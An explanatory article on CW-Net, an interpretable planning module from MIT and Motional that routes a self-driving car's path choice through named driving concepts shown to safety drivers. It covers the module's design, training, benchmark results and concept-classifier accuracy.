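# CW-Net: the MIT and Motional study of a self-driving car that explains its decisions

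## What was published, and what a self-driving car's planner does

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) is a software module for self-driving cars. It sits inside the software that chooses the car's path, and it makes that choice depend on named driving situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". It shows these names on a screen while the car drives. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the driverless-car company Motional built it because many self-driving cars choose their paths with neural networks, whose decisions come with no readable explanation. They found that people who saw the named situations understood more accurately why the car acted as it did and were better at predicting its next move. On a test track, the display also helped a driver notice that some of the car's stops had causes other than the obvious ones.

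The paper has nine authors, seven of whom worked at Motional, which also supplied the car. The lead author, Eoin Kenny, was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and has since become a senior AI researcher at J.P. Morgan Chase, according to *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, an article on the website of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. The two senior authors are Momchil Tomov, a staff research scientist at Motional, and Julie Shah, a professor in that department who directs MIT's Interactive Robotics Group. Laura Major, Motional's president and chief executive, is also an author. She and Shah had earlier written a book about people and robots, *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* (2020).

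Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues posted *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* as a preprint on 27 November 2024. They revised it in December 2025 and again in June 2026, and *Nature* published it under the same title on 2 September 2026. The 2024 preprint reports a single online experiment with 120 people. The published paper has one experiment with nine Motional experts and 30 nonexperts and another with 99 participants, according to *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a news report by The Rundown AI. Figures from the 2024 preprint may therefore have no counterpart in the *Nature* paper.

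### From the sensors to the wheels

The preprint divides the car's software into three parts, which run in sequence many times during a drive. Suppose the car is driving itself down a two-lane street, and a delivery van has stopped ahead with two wheels on the kerb.

The perception system first turns raw data from the cameras and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, into a list of objects and their positions, such as a van ahead on the right, a cyclist behind it, and a car coming the other way. The planner receives this list together with the map and the route. In the car that Kenny and colleagues tested, the planner never received the camera images.

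The planner then generates a set of candidate trajectories, which are possible paths over the next stretch of road. One might stop behind the van, another might slow down and edge around it, and a third might continue at full speed. The last part of the planner, the reward layer, scores each candidate by how closely it resembles what a human driver would do there, and the planner picks the one with the highest score. The preprint's planner learned to score from 80 hours of expert human driving through inverse reinforcement learning, a technique that infers a scoring rule that gives the highest scores to the choices people actually made.

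Finally, the controller steers, accelerates and brakes so that the car follows the chosen path. By then the van is a little closer, the sensors have new data, and the cycle starts again.

MIT AeroAstro uses "planner" more loosely, for a "brain" that takes in the camera and lidar data and does everything up to choosing the path. The narrower meaning is more useful for following the study, because an object can be on the perception system's list and still have no effect on the path, as happened with a cyclist on the test track. The test car also had rule-based safety systems, separate from the planner, that could overrule it and brake.

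### Why watching a stop is not enough

If engineers had written the planner as a set of rules, they could trace a puzzling stop to the rule that caused it, such as one that makes the car brake when an object lies within so many metres on its path. The planner is instead a neural network, shaped by thousands of small adjustments during training that nobody chose one by one. It represents each candidate trajectory and the scene together as a long row of numbers, which the reward layer reduces to a single score. An engineer can print out every number in the row, but none is labelled "van" or "cone". Because the network's reasons cannot be read from its internal numbers, the original version, without CW-Net, is called the black-box planner.

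The car's behaviour reveals little about why it acted. If it stops in a quiet lot with a traffic cone beside it and some parked cars a few metres away, the planner may have reacted to the cone or to the parked cars. It may have treated the scene like those in its training data where a vehicle had stopped ahead, although nothing is there now. Or it may have chosen a path straight ahead, and the backup system braked. These possibilities look the same from the driver's seat. The Rundown AI notes that when a car stops near a cyclist, an observer can learn little about whether the planner allowed for the cyclist or another safety system stepped in.

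What the driver should do next depends on what caused the stop. If it was the cone, somebody can move it. If it was the backup system, the planner was about to drive on, and the driver has been relying on the last safeguard without knowing it.

Phantom braking is braking with no real hazard ahead, as when a car on an empty road stops for a vehicle that does not exist. It can be dangerous even at low speed. In MIT AeroAstro's example, the stopped car may block the path of an oncoming emergency vehicle.

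During tests, a trained safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when the car makes a mistake, for instance by braking when it fails to slow for someone on a crossing. In the preprint's tests, the safety driver drove by hand between runs, switched on self-driving mode at the start of each run and watched how the car behaved. A support engineer and a researcher rode along.

A safety driver's timing depends on a mental model, which is the driver's idea of why the car acts as it does and what it will do next. A driver who has seen the car stop three times beside a cone will expect it to stop at the next cone, and may be less ready for a stop elsewhere. Even if something else is causing the stops, "it stops for the cone" predicts every stop at that spot as long as the cone stays there, so the driver may not notice the mistake for some time. Kenny and colleagues argue that poor communication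 between car and driver has contributed to several well-known accidents, some of them fatal.

CW-Net explains the car's decisions using concepts, which are named types of driving situation. It assigns each concept a probability. For example, as the car approaches a van stopped on the kerb, the probability of "approaching stopped vehicle" should rise. Three concepts matter most in the study, and the preprint abbreviates them as ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle"), CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") and BIKE ("close to cyclist"). The dashboard showed their probabilities as percentages, next to a map with the detected objects and the planned path.

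It is easy to show names on a screen, but harder to establish whether they have anything to do with the driving. *Explaining vision-based driving models* (Zablocki, 2025) separates explaining an existing black-box model from designing a model that people can understand in the first place. Explanations of the first kind are post-hoc, which means that they come from something that did not make the decision, either alongside the decision or afterwards. For example, a language model that is given a video of the stop might write "the car stopped because of the cone". That may be correct, but the language model played no part in the braking, and its sentence would read just as well if it were wrong.

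Zablocki calls an explanation faithful when it accurately reflects the model's processing. Kenny and colleagues claim that CW-Net's explanations are causally faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the decision. If the car brakes while the screen reads "approaching stopped vehicle", the explanation is causally faithful when the planner chose the braking path because it gave that concept a high probability. The claim rests on the module's design, in which the reward layer scores each path using only the concepts.

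An explanation is faithful in this sense if it correctly describes why the planner acted, even if it is wrong about the road. When the car stops for a vehicle that is not there, "approaching stopped vehicle" can still be the true reason for the stop. That explanation is useful to a safety driver because it exposes the error.

### Motional and its experimental planner

Hyundai and the car-parts supplier Aptiv formed Motional in 2020, and the company nearly failed four years later. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (2026), Aptiv withdrew its backing in early 2024, Motional cut about 40% of its staff that May, and Hyundai, now the majority owner, invested another $1 billion. The first CW-Net preprint appeared six months after the cuts.

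Motional has driven more than a million miles in self-driving mode in Las Vegas and began a pilot there with the ride-hailing company Uber in 2022, with safety operators on board, according to Hong (2026), in *현대차그룹 모셔널, 라스베이거스서 우버로 '완전 무인' 로보택시 영업 개시*. A new service on the Uber app started in March 2026 with a person behind the wheel, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. On 2 December 2026, after safety reviews by Hyundai, Uber and the testing firm TÜV SÜD, Motional began running the service with no one behind the wheel.

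Nam (2026) reports in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* that the cars are electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s that drive without human help inside a set area, and that passengers pay ordinary fares. The service covers the Strip and downtown but not yet the airport. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* that the fleet had a handful of vehicles at launch, with more to follow by the end of the year.

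Passengers in these cars have a touchscreen that shows the route and what the car has detected, including cones and cyclists. The screen does not show which of those objects changed the car's path, which is the question CW-Net addresses.

However, the study's results do not describe the cars now operating on the Strip. Tomov (2026) says in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account of the research, that the team used an earlier, experimental version of the company's planning system, which had competitive performance but "notable gaps". Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Motional has since switched to a single AI system that handles everything from sensing the road to steering. The planner in the study was a separate part that received its list of objects from a perception system.

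In simulation, the planner was competitive with leading entries in a public planning competition but somewhat weak at pulling away from a standstill. Kenny and colleagues saw this weakness as an opportunity to study explanations of undesirable behaviour. An experiment on mental models needs such behaviour, because if the car never surprises drivers, they have no reason to correct their mental model of it. But with a planner like this one, the number of odd stops in the study is a poor guide to how often a finished robotaxi would make one, and explanations could help more here than they might in a car that seldom errs.

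### The test track and the Las Vegas recordings

Accounts of where this took place seem to differ. MIT AeroAstro describes road tests on a private track. Tomov writes that the car collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with an experienced safety operator in the driver's seat. A reader could easily take that to mean CW-Net drove the car through city traffic.

The two descriptions are consistent because they refer to different drives, some that tested the planner and others that supplied material for online experiments. According to the 2024 preprint, all the tests of CW-Net on the real car took place on "a closed course or private lot", and its online experiment re-created events from those tests. According to MIT AeroAstro, the later online studies used real driving situations captured on Las Vegas roads. The Rundown AI reports that a person was driving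 the car manually during the public-road recordings, which were used in the experiment with 99 participants.

All the evidence about CW-Net from a car that was driving itself therefore comes from a private lot, where the team could remove a cone and repeat the same approach. The Las Vegas recordings include ordinary traffic, but a person was driving, so the planner's chosen path did not control the car.

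## How CW-Net puts driving concepts inside the planner

CW-Net changes only the last stage of the black-box planner. It adds new parts after the network describes a possible path in numbers and before the network scores it. The description below follows the stages in the order they run and uses the letters from the 2024 preprint.

### From the scene to a score

The scene encoder, H, is a neural network that turns the list of objects, the map and the route into a row of numbers, h. The planner handles one scene per cycle, so each cycle has one h.

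The trajectory generator, G, proposes 146 candidate trajectories. It builds 143 of them by fixed rules and takes the other three from a network pretrained to forecast motion in traffic. The planner can choose only from these candidates.

Next, the joint encoder, E, combines h with one candidate trajectory and produces a new row of numbers that describes this path in this scene. E does so separately for each of the 146 candidates. The reward layer, R, then reduces each row to a single score. If τ<sub>i</sub> stands for one of the candidates, its score is

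$$r_i = R(E(h, \tau_i))$$

and the car follows the candidate with the highest score.

This way of planning comes from DriveIRL, an earlier Motional planner. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes how DriveIRL generates paths, removes the unsafe ones and scores the rest. Tung Phan-Minh, Sang Uk Lee and Momchil Tomov worked on DriveIRL and later on CW-Net.

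DriveIRL, for example, uses rules to generate candidate paths. It combines a range of constant accelerations, from hard braking at 5 metres per second squared to moderate speeding up at 1.5, with curves that bring the car smoothly back to its route. Many of these paths overlap on the map and differ only in the car's speed, so for a planner of this kind, deciding whether to stop or drive on is mostly a choice between speeds along the same line.

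DriveIRL then discards dangerous candidate paths using a simple rule. It simulates the car following each path for one second and then braking firmly, while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. If the gap would fall below 1.5 metres, it rejects the path. This leaves the neural network to rank the remaining paths on things that are hard to put into rules, such as how much room to leave and how gently to slow down.

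### Learning to score paths from human driving

Engineers wrote the scoring rule by hand in older planners. Phan-Minh and colleagues call this painstaking work, because a change that improves the driving in one kind of situation often makes it worse in another. DriveIRL instead uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn the rule from recordings of a skilled driver.

Training goes through the recordings moment by moment. At each moment the generator proposes its candidates, and the training program finds the one that lies closest to what the human driver actually did. Call that candidate τ*. The network's scores for all the candidates then become probabilities:

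$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{e^{r(\tau^*)}}{\sum_{\tau} e^{r(\tau)}}$$

For example, if three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the human drove the second path, training adjusts the network to raise that path's probability and lower the other two. Over many thousands of these adjustments, the network learns to give high scores to the kind of path a good driver would take, including in scenes that are not in the recordings.

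The target is the candidate path nearest to the one the human drove, because the human's exact path is not among the options when the car is driving itself. When Phan-Minh and colleagues trained on the exact human path instead, the planner's comfort score in simulation fell from 0.84 to 0.55.

Driving data are also very uneven. In the DriveIRL dataset the car was going straight in 89.6% of scenarios, while it approached a stopped vehicle in only 8.4%. A network can do well on average by mastering the common cases and neglecting the rare ones. To counter this, DriveIRL uses the focal loss, which multiplies the ordinary penalty by an extra factor:

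$$\text{loss} = -(1 - P)^{\gamma} \log P$$

Here P is the probability the network gives the right answer, and γ was 2. When P is 90%, the factor is 0.01 and the case hardly counts, while at 10% the factor is 0.81 and most of the penalty remains. Training therefore focuses on the cases the network still gets wrong. In the DriveIRL tests, this modestly raised the safety score, from 0.910 to 0.925.

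Phan-Minh and colleagues had about 556 hours of driving on and around the Las Vegas Strip and used three-fifths of it for training. The planner in the CW-Net study learned by the same method from only 80 hours. DriveIRL also drove on the Strip with an operator at the wheel. With its safety filter on, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in areas where the test required it. Without the filter, it drove 8.8 of 11 miles, and the operator twice stepped in because the car was behaving badly.

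DriveIRL was already somewhat more readable than an ordinary neural network. It computed six measurements for every path, such as the time until a collision and the sharpest change in acceleration (maximum jerk), turned each into a partial score, and combined the scores in a weighted sum. An engineer could see that a path had lost points under "time to collision". However, the network adjusted each partial score based on the other five measurements, so a low score there might partly reflect the car's speed relative to the limit. Safety drivers also don't think in terms of maximum jerk, and CW-Net's concepts are closer to the words they would use.

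### Replacing the reward layer

CW-Net removes R and puts two new parts in its place. The concept classifier, C, takes the same row of numbers that R used to receive and turns it into one probability for each concept. A new reward layer, R', takes those probabilities and turns them into a score:

$$r'_i = R'(C(E(h, \tau_i)))$$

R' receives only the concept probabilities, and the claim of causal faithfulness depends on this. If two candidate paths have identical concept probabilities, R' must give them identical scores, however different they look on the road. This makes CW-Net similar to concept bottleneck models, which pass their information through named concepts before giving an answer. The researchers also built a parallel version that displays the concepts but leaves the choice of path to the original R.

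H, G and E stay frozen, so training CW-Net does not change their parameters, but R no longer takes part in the driving. MIT AeroAstro's statement that CW-Net leaves the original deep learning model unaltered is therefore true only of H, G and E.

Because the encoders are frozen, Motional does not have to retrain its planner from scratch. Freezing them also affects what a concept probability can mean, because C works only from the row of numbers that E produces. If E learned to discard a fact about the scene because it did not help E imitate human drivers, C cannot recover that fact. A low probability for "close to cyclist" may therefore mean that the planner's own description of the scene contains little or nothing about the cyclist, even though the perception system listed the cyclist. A separate network that used the same object list could report the cyclist correctly, but the driver would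 learn nothing about the planner from that report.

C assigns its probabilities to a path and a scene together. It estimates roughly whether the car would be approaching a stopped vehicle if it took a given path. The answer is yes for a path that runs up to the van's bumper and no for one that turns off before the van. If C described only the scene, every candidate path would get the same probabilities, R' would give all 146 the same score, and the planner would have no way to choose.

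### What the concepts mean

The preprint describes one set of eight concepts and another of ten. The names of the eight are the same as those of the tags that Phan-Minh and colleagues used to sort the DriveIRL recordings. In DriveIRL, each tag had an exact rule:

| Concept | DriveIRL's rule |
|---|---|
| Straight | The car drives straight and its heading changes by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) |
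| Right | The car turns right by more than 60 degrees |
| Left | The car turns left by more than 60 degrees |
| Stopped | The car does not move at any point |
| Slow | The car drives slower than 2.64 metres per second (about 9.5 km/h) |
| Intersection | The car passes through an intersection, whatever the traffic light shows |
| Close | The car would take less than 1.7 seconds, at its present speed, to cover the distance to the vehicle ahead |
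| Approaching stopped vehicle | The car is moving towards a stopped vehicle ahead and comes within 10 metres of it |

The CW-Net preprint sets different thresholds for "slow" and "close", so these two rows show the kind of rule used, not the exact values behind the dashboard. "Close to cyclist" belongs to the set of ten, not the set of eight.

The tags overlap. If a car is driving slowly straight through an intersection towards a stopped bus, four tags apply at once. The probabilities on the dashboard therefore do not have to add up to 100%.

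The names are also less precise than the rules. DriveIRL's rule defines "close" by the time gap to the vehicle ahead rather than by distance. At 10 metres per second, the label applies when that vehicle is less than 17 metres away, but at 2 metres per second it applies only below 3.4 metres. A parked car half a metre from the door would not count, because it isn't ahead. A safety driver who sees "close to another vehicle" will probably think of nearness in general, so a label that is correct by the rule can still give the driver a slightly wrong idea.

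These rules depend only on positions, speeds and the map, so a computer can use them to label millions of training cases without anyone looking at the recordings. It can also label paths that nobody drove by calculating where the car would have been. CW-Net needs these labels because C has to evaluate all the candidate paths, and only one of them resembles what the human did.

### A worked example with invented numbers

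In this simplified example, the earlier delivery van is still on the kerb, and a cyclist is pulling out to pass it. There are three candidate trajectories instead of 146, and three concepts, ASV, CLOSE and BIKE. R' is simplified to multiply each probability by a fixed weight and add up the results. The weights are +1 for ASV, −2 for CLOSE and −3 for BIKE. These weights and all the numbers below are invented.

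| Candidate trajectory | ASV | CLOSE | BIKE | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Edge around the van | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −2.0 |
| Continue at full speed | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −3.3 |

The score for stopping is 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.4. This is the highest of the three scores, so the car stops behind the van. The dashboard shows the concept probabilities for the chosen path: "approaching stopped vehicle" at 90%, "close to another vehicle" at 50% and "close to cyclist" at 10%.

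Training sets the weights, and a positive weight for ASV means only that the planner tended to choose paths with that label over the alternatives in the same scene. This makes sense because people often drive up to stopped vehicles and wait behind them.

Stopping and driving on at full speed both have an ASV value of 0.9, so ASV adds the same amount to both scores. The difference between the scores comes entirely from CLOSE and BIKE. A concept affects the planner's ranking when its value differs between candidates.

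Without the cyclist, BIKE would be zero for all three paths. The scores would be −0.1 for stopping, +0.1 for edging around the van and −0.9 for driving on, so the car would edge around the van. In this example, the car therefore stopped because of the cyclist. Yet the dashboard showed "close to cyclist" at 10% while the car was stopping, because the chosen path was the one that kept well away from the bicycle. The high value that made the car stop belonged to a rejected path, which the dashboard doesn't show.

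Real weights may not produce this effect often, but nothing in the design prevents it. A high reading on the dashboard describes the path the car is taking. To find out why the planner chose that path, an engineer also needs the readings for the paths it rejected. CW-Net computes all of them, so they can be recorded, even if 146 sets of percentages would be useless to a driver.

### Two things to learn at once

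Training CW-Net involves reducing two losses, which are numbers that measure how wrong the network is. One loss is meant to make C's probabilities match the names of the concepts, and the other is meant to make R' choose sensible paths.

The concept loss compares the probabilities with the labels. Suppose the label for concept k is 1 when the concept applies to a path and 0 when it does not. The standard penalty for a probability p<sub>k</sub> is −log p<sub>k</sub> when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p<sub>k</sub>) when it is 0. If the car would come within 10 metres of a stopped van, the penalty is about 0.1 when C gives ASV a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 when C gives it 0.1.

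The planner loss compares the new choice of path with the old one. Let τ<sub>b</sub> be the candidate to which the black-box planner gave its highest score. Turning the new scores into probabilities in the same way as before, the loss can be written as

$$L_{\text{planner}} = -\log \frac{e^{r'_b}}{\sum_i e^{r'_i}}$$

It is small when CW-Net also puts τ<sub>b</sub> clearly ahead of the other candidates. The total is the plain sum of the two, with equal weight on each:

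$$L = L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{planner}}$$

Each loss guards against a failure that the other would allow. With the planner loss alone, nothing would tie C's eight or ten outputs to their labels. The output labeled "left" might come to represent a mixture of speed and distance that helped rank paths, which would make the label on the dashboard meaningless. If C were trained only on the concept loss, it might name every situation correctly and still blur the distinctions that R' needs to tell a good path from a slightly worse one. Equal weighting is a compromise, and a different balance would probably make either the names or the driving more accurate and the other less so.

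CW-Net's training also uses the focal loss, because a classifier can be more than 90% accurate on a concept as rare as ASV without ever detecting it.

The planner loss trains CW-Net to match the decisions of the black-box planner rather than those of a human driver. According to MIT AeroAstro, the researchers did this so that the module would not make the driving worse. Training one network to copy another's behaviour is called distillation. Because CW-Net copies the planner, it also learns the planner's faults, including the odd stops that the study needed.

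R' is never a perfect copy of the old R, though, and when the two disagree, the car follows R'. Strictly speaking, the explanations on the screen therefore explain CW-Net's decisions. They apply to the original planner to the extent that it and CW-Net make the same choices, which the researchers measured.

### How much data

MIT AeroAstro says the training set has 130 million examples of scenes, each with several labelled concepts. The preprint instead describes two datasets, one of 500,000 scenes and one of 3 million, with 141 further trajectories for every scene. That makes 70.5 million and 423 million further trajectories, respectively.

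Later revisions could explain why neither number is 130 million. It is less clear what one "example" means. The preprint's large totals count pairs, each made of one scene and one path through it. The 130 million probably counts pairs too, though this is an inference from the preprint. At 141 paths per scene, it would correspond to about 920,000 scenes, which falls between the sizes of the preprint's two datasets. If it meant 130 million separate scenes, recorded ten times a second, Motional would have needed about 3,600 hours of driving, but the planner learned from 80 hours.

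The 141 paths through one scene share the same street, weather and parked van. C can learn a lot from them about how a concept changes from one path to the next, which it needs for ranking, but much less about unfamiliar streets and vehicles. MIT AeroAstro credits the large dataset with enabling CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. The number of different scenes is a better guide to how well the data covers that range than the number of paths, and the number of different places would be better still.

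### From stored examples to general concepts

CW-Net grew out of the Prototype-Wrapper Network (PW-Net), an earlier method that explained decisions by pointing to examples. Kenny, Tucker and Shah presented it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (2023). Like CW-Net, PW-Net wraps around a network that has already learned its task and makes that network's decisions pass through something people can understand. In PW-Net, this is a prototype, a typical situation that a person has chosen in advance.

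A copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of scientific software, explains the idea with a simulated racing car. The researchers chose prototypes for turning right, turning left, accelerating and braking. When the car reaches a new bend, PW-Net measures how closely the situation resembles each prototype. If it is most like the prototypes for "turn left" and "accelerate", the car turns left and accelerates, and that resemblance is the explanation for its action. The approach follows case-based reasoning, an old tradition in artificial intelligence in which a system deals with a new problem by finding similar ones it has met before.

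Borzillo, Ragno and Capobianco, in *Understanding Deep RL agent decisions*, set out the mechanism in detail. The original network's encoder turns the situation into a row of numbers, as E does in CW-Net. A small projection layer, one for each prototype, then transforms the row so that it can be compared with that prototype. If d is the distance between the two, the similarity is

$$\text{sim} = \log \frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

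where ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match has a similarity of about 9.2. At a distance of 1 it has already dropped to 0.7, and at a distance of 3 to 0.1. Only close matches count for much. Finally, PW-Net multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results to get the strength of each action.

People choose both the prototypes and these final weights by hand. Only the projection layers learn, by imitating the original network. This makes PW-Net's last step unusually easy to understand. For example, a person set the weight that makes resemblance to the "turn left" prototype turn the wheel to the left, and anyone can check that weight.

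In tests by Borzillo and colleagues, PW-Net drove about as well as the original network, scoring 218.6 on the racing game against 218.4. It did slightly worse on the video game Pong, scoring 10.7 against 11.9. Kenny, Tucker and Shah found in a user study that people were better at judging when to trust the system, and did better at their task, with PW-Net than with standard explanation methods or no explanation.

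The weak point was that people had to choose the prototypes. When Borzillo and colleagues tested a variant that learned its own prototypes and final weights, the racing score fell by about half, to 112. Their improved method for learning prototypes brought it back to 219, so learned prototypes can replace hand-picked ones if the learning method is designed with care. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, object that hand-picked prototypes are expensive, hard to scale up and inconsistent from one task to another. One of their test cases is a simulated human body that has to stand up using 17 controls. Its state is a long list of measurements with no picture, and it is hard to see how anyone would pick a typical example of one joint's movement from it.

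The researchers' own method selects prototypes automatically and scored 220.9 on the racing game, against 220.7 with hand-picked ones. They then showed 25 people the automatic prototypes and told another 25 only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups rated the car's safe driving similarly. In unfamiliar scenes where the car failed, the people who had seen prototypes were better at anticipating trouble. However, people slightly preferred the hand-picked examples for most actions.

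Prototypes are harder to use on city streets than on a racetrack. The racing car has only a few actions, so each can have a typical picture. Motional's planner ranks 146 paths that it regenerates many times during a drive, so there is no fixed list of actions to attach pictures to. A concept such as "approaching stopped vehicle" avoids this problem because it covers a van on a kerb, a bus at its stop and the end of a queue, and applies to any path through these scenes. It also fits on a dashboard, where a safety driver can take in three words and a percentage but would have no time to compare the road with a photograph of another road.

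A person looking at a prototype can judge whether the two situations are alike, and may notice that they are alike in the wrong way, but a percentage gives them nothing to compare. Vamshi and Yang raise this point against concept-based methods in general, and add that such methods usually need either a vocabulary fixed in advance or a dataset with concept labels. CW-Net needs both. Its reward layer also learns its own weights, so nobody has decided beforehand how a high value of ASV should affect a path's score. The name on the screen is readable, but an engineer has to look up how it connects to the braking.

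The fixed vocabulary is probably the more serious limitation. The eight concepts include nothing for a pedestrian, a traffic cone or a red light. If a planner with that set stops for somebody on a crossing, the pedestrian can affect the score only by changing the values of those eight concepts. "Slow" might go from 0.6 to 0.7 on some paths, or ASV might rise although no vehicle has stopped. Even without pedestrians, eight yes-or-no answers could not separate 146 paths that often differ only slightly in speed, so R' has to rely on small differences between the probabilities. The car acts on the full probabilities, but the driver sees only each concept's name and a rounded percentage. The small differences can carry information that the name does not describe, which researchers call leakage.

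## How well CW-Net drives and names concepts

A planner that ranks paths using only eight or ten probabilities could easily drive worse than one that uses the whole row of numbers. Kenny and colleagues tested whether CW-Net did by running it and the black-box planner in nuPlan, a public benchmark that Motional built from recordings of real driving. The 2024 preprint reports results for three types of scenario, with 968, 1,099 and 919 scenarios. In one type, the car starts from rest, which was a weakness of the original planner.

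### Driving in a closed loop

The simulations were closed-loop, so the planner's choices moved the simulated car. Motional's *International Teams Advance AV Research in 2023 nuPlan Challenge* (2023) explains that in an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path at every step and the simulator scores it, but the car follows the path the human driver took. If the planner steers slightly towards the kerb, the next step puts the car back on the human's path, so errors never build up. In a closed loop, a planner that brakes too late for a van is closer to it at the next step and has to respond from there.

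A planner can score well in open-loop tests and still drive badly. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), which describes the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan competition, reports that the best open-loop results came from using only the centre line of the lane and ignoring the rest of the map and all other road users. A car that drove this way would hit any vehicle stopped in its lane, so the closed-loop test was the right one for CW-Net.

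The difficulty with closed-loop tests is deciding how the other traffic should behave. The simplest method is to replay the recorded traffic. But if the simulated car waits longer at a junction than the human driver did, the car behind may keep to its recorded path and drive straight through it. The other method makes the surrounding vehicles react, and nuPlan's standard rule for this is the Intelligent Driver Model. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) notes that vehicles following this rule do not detect cars in adjacent lanes, so they do not respond when the simulated car tries to change lanes.

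These flaws matter less for judging whether CW-Net drives as well as the planner it copies, because both face the same artificial traffic. Rare situations are a bigger worry. *When Planners Meet Reality* altered scenarios to create extreme cases and found that every learned planner it tested got abruptly worse at its limits, while rule-based planners maintained reasonable basic behaviour. Two planners with nearly equal average scores over a thousand scenarios could still fail in different ones.

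### The difference of less than 1%

The preprint compares the two planners on how far the car gets, how often it collides and how far it strays from the human driver's path.

| Measure | What it describes | CW-Net compared with the black-box planner |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | How far the car gets along the route | Less than 1% apart |
| Collisions | How often the car hits something | Less than 1% apart |
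| Distance error | How far the car is from where the human driver went | Less than 1% apart, except for two errors when starting from rest, where CW-Net was better by slightly more than 1% |

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, defines progress as the distance the car covers along the human driver's route, divided by the distance the human covered. The benchmark counts a collision against the planner only if the car could be responsible, for example because it hit a stopped vehicle or the vehicle in front. The planner is not penalized if another vehicle hits the car from behind.

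Distance error is harder to interpret in a closed loop. A car that waits two seconds longer than the human driver at a junction will be many metres behind for the rest of the scenario, even if waiting was sensible. For a planner that is slow to pull away, though, a smaller error probably means the car set off a little sooner. This improvement is probably accidental, because CW-Net was trained to match the black-box planner, not to correct its faults.

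The preprint therefore supports the claim that CW-Net drives about as well as the planner it was built from. It can't show whether one of them is slightly safer, because a difference of one percentage point in collisions is only about ten scenarios in a set of about a thousand. Chance results in a few scenarios could produce or hide a difference that small.

In Motional's post, Tomov writes that the researchers benchmarked CW-Net against "top autonomous driving algorithms" and found a difference in driving capability of less than 1%. In the preprint, that figure comes from comparing CW-Net with its own black-box planner. The preprint separately describes this planner as competitive with leading competition entries, and Tomov may have merged the two statements. The researchers may also have added a new comparison when they revised the paper.

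The distinction matters because a small difference is expected between a network and a copy trained to imitate it, but the top entries in the 2023 competition had little in common. According to Motional, the winner combined a rule-based planner with a learned forecasting module, while the second and third teams trained networks to imitate human drivers. For CW-Net to be within 1% of all of them, they would have to be within 2% of one another.

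### How often the two planners chose the same path

The preprint reports that CW-Net made the same choice as the black-box planner in 94 to 95% of cases. This compares their decisions more directly than average scores do, since the averages could match even if one planner were better at junctions and the other at following traffic.

This is close agreement, since picking at random from 146 candidates would produce the same choice less than 1% of the time. It is less remarkable than that comparison suggests, because a car on an open road should nearly always keep going in its lane, and any reasonable planner will favour the same few paths. The remaining 5 or 6% could include both trivial and serious disagreements. Many candidates follow the same line at slightly different speeds, so choosing a neighbouring one would hardly change the ride, but driving on where the original planner would have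 stopped also counts as a single disagreement.

CW-Net's explanations apply to the original planner only where the two agree. They may disagree more often in unusual scenes, where the best candidates have similar scores and a driver most wants an explanation. Disagreements spread evenly over all situations would rarely cause trouble, but an overall percentage is not enough to tell which is the case.

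### How often the concept names were right

CW-Net was much worse at naming situations than at driving. Kenny and colleagues held back 5% of the training data to test the concept classifier. The preprint reports an average accuracy of 54% across the concepts, with a precision of 23%, a recall of 77% and an F1 score of 0.31.

Accuracy is the share of all yes-or-no answers that are right. The classifier's 54% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin, however rare the concept is. Accuracy treats all errors alike, while precision and recall separate false alarms from misses. Precision, the share of detections that were correct, was 23%. Recall, the share of true cases that the classifier detected, was 77%. The classifier therefore missed fairly few cases but raised many false alarms.

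The F1 score combines precision and recall in one number:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does, so a classifier can't get a good score by detecting everything. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gives about 0.35 rather than the reported 0.31, presumably because the researchers calculated F1 for each concept and then averaged the results.

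That average covers very different results. SLOW, the concept for driving slowly, had an F1 of 0.82, while BIKE had an F1 of 0.00, which means the classifier correctly identified practically no cyclists. The difference makes sense because a planner that chooses mostly between speeds has to represent speed well. Speed also depends only on the path, whereas passing close to a cyclist depends on where the cyclist is too.

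ASV, the concept behind the dashboard's "approaching stopped vehicle", had an accuracy of 0.55, a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.89. Together these three figures determine how many errors of each kind the classifier makes in 1,000 cases:

| | Classifier detects ASV | Classifier does not detect ASV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car would be approaching a stopped vehicle | 109 | 14 | 123 |
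| It would not | 436 | 441 | 877 |
| Total | 545 | 455 | 1,000 |

If n of 1,000 cases are true, the classifier finds 0.89n of them and misses 0.11n. Only one detection in five is correct, so there are four false alarms for every correct detection, or 3.56n. Misses and false alarms together make 3.67n errors. An accuracy of 0.55 means 450 errors in 1,000 cases, so n is about 123. These counts are not in the preprint. They are calculated from rounded figures, so the number of true cases could be anywhere between about 117 and 128, and the number of false alarms between about 431 and 442.

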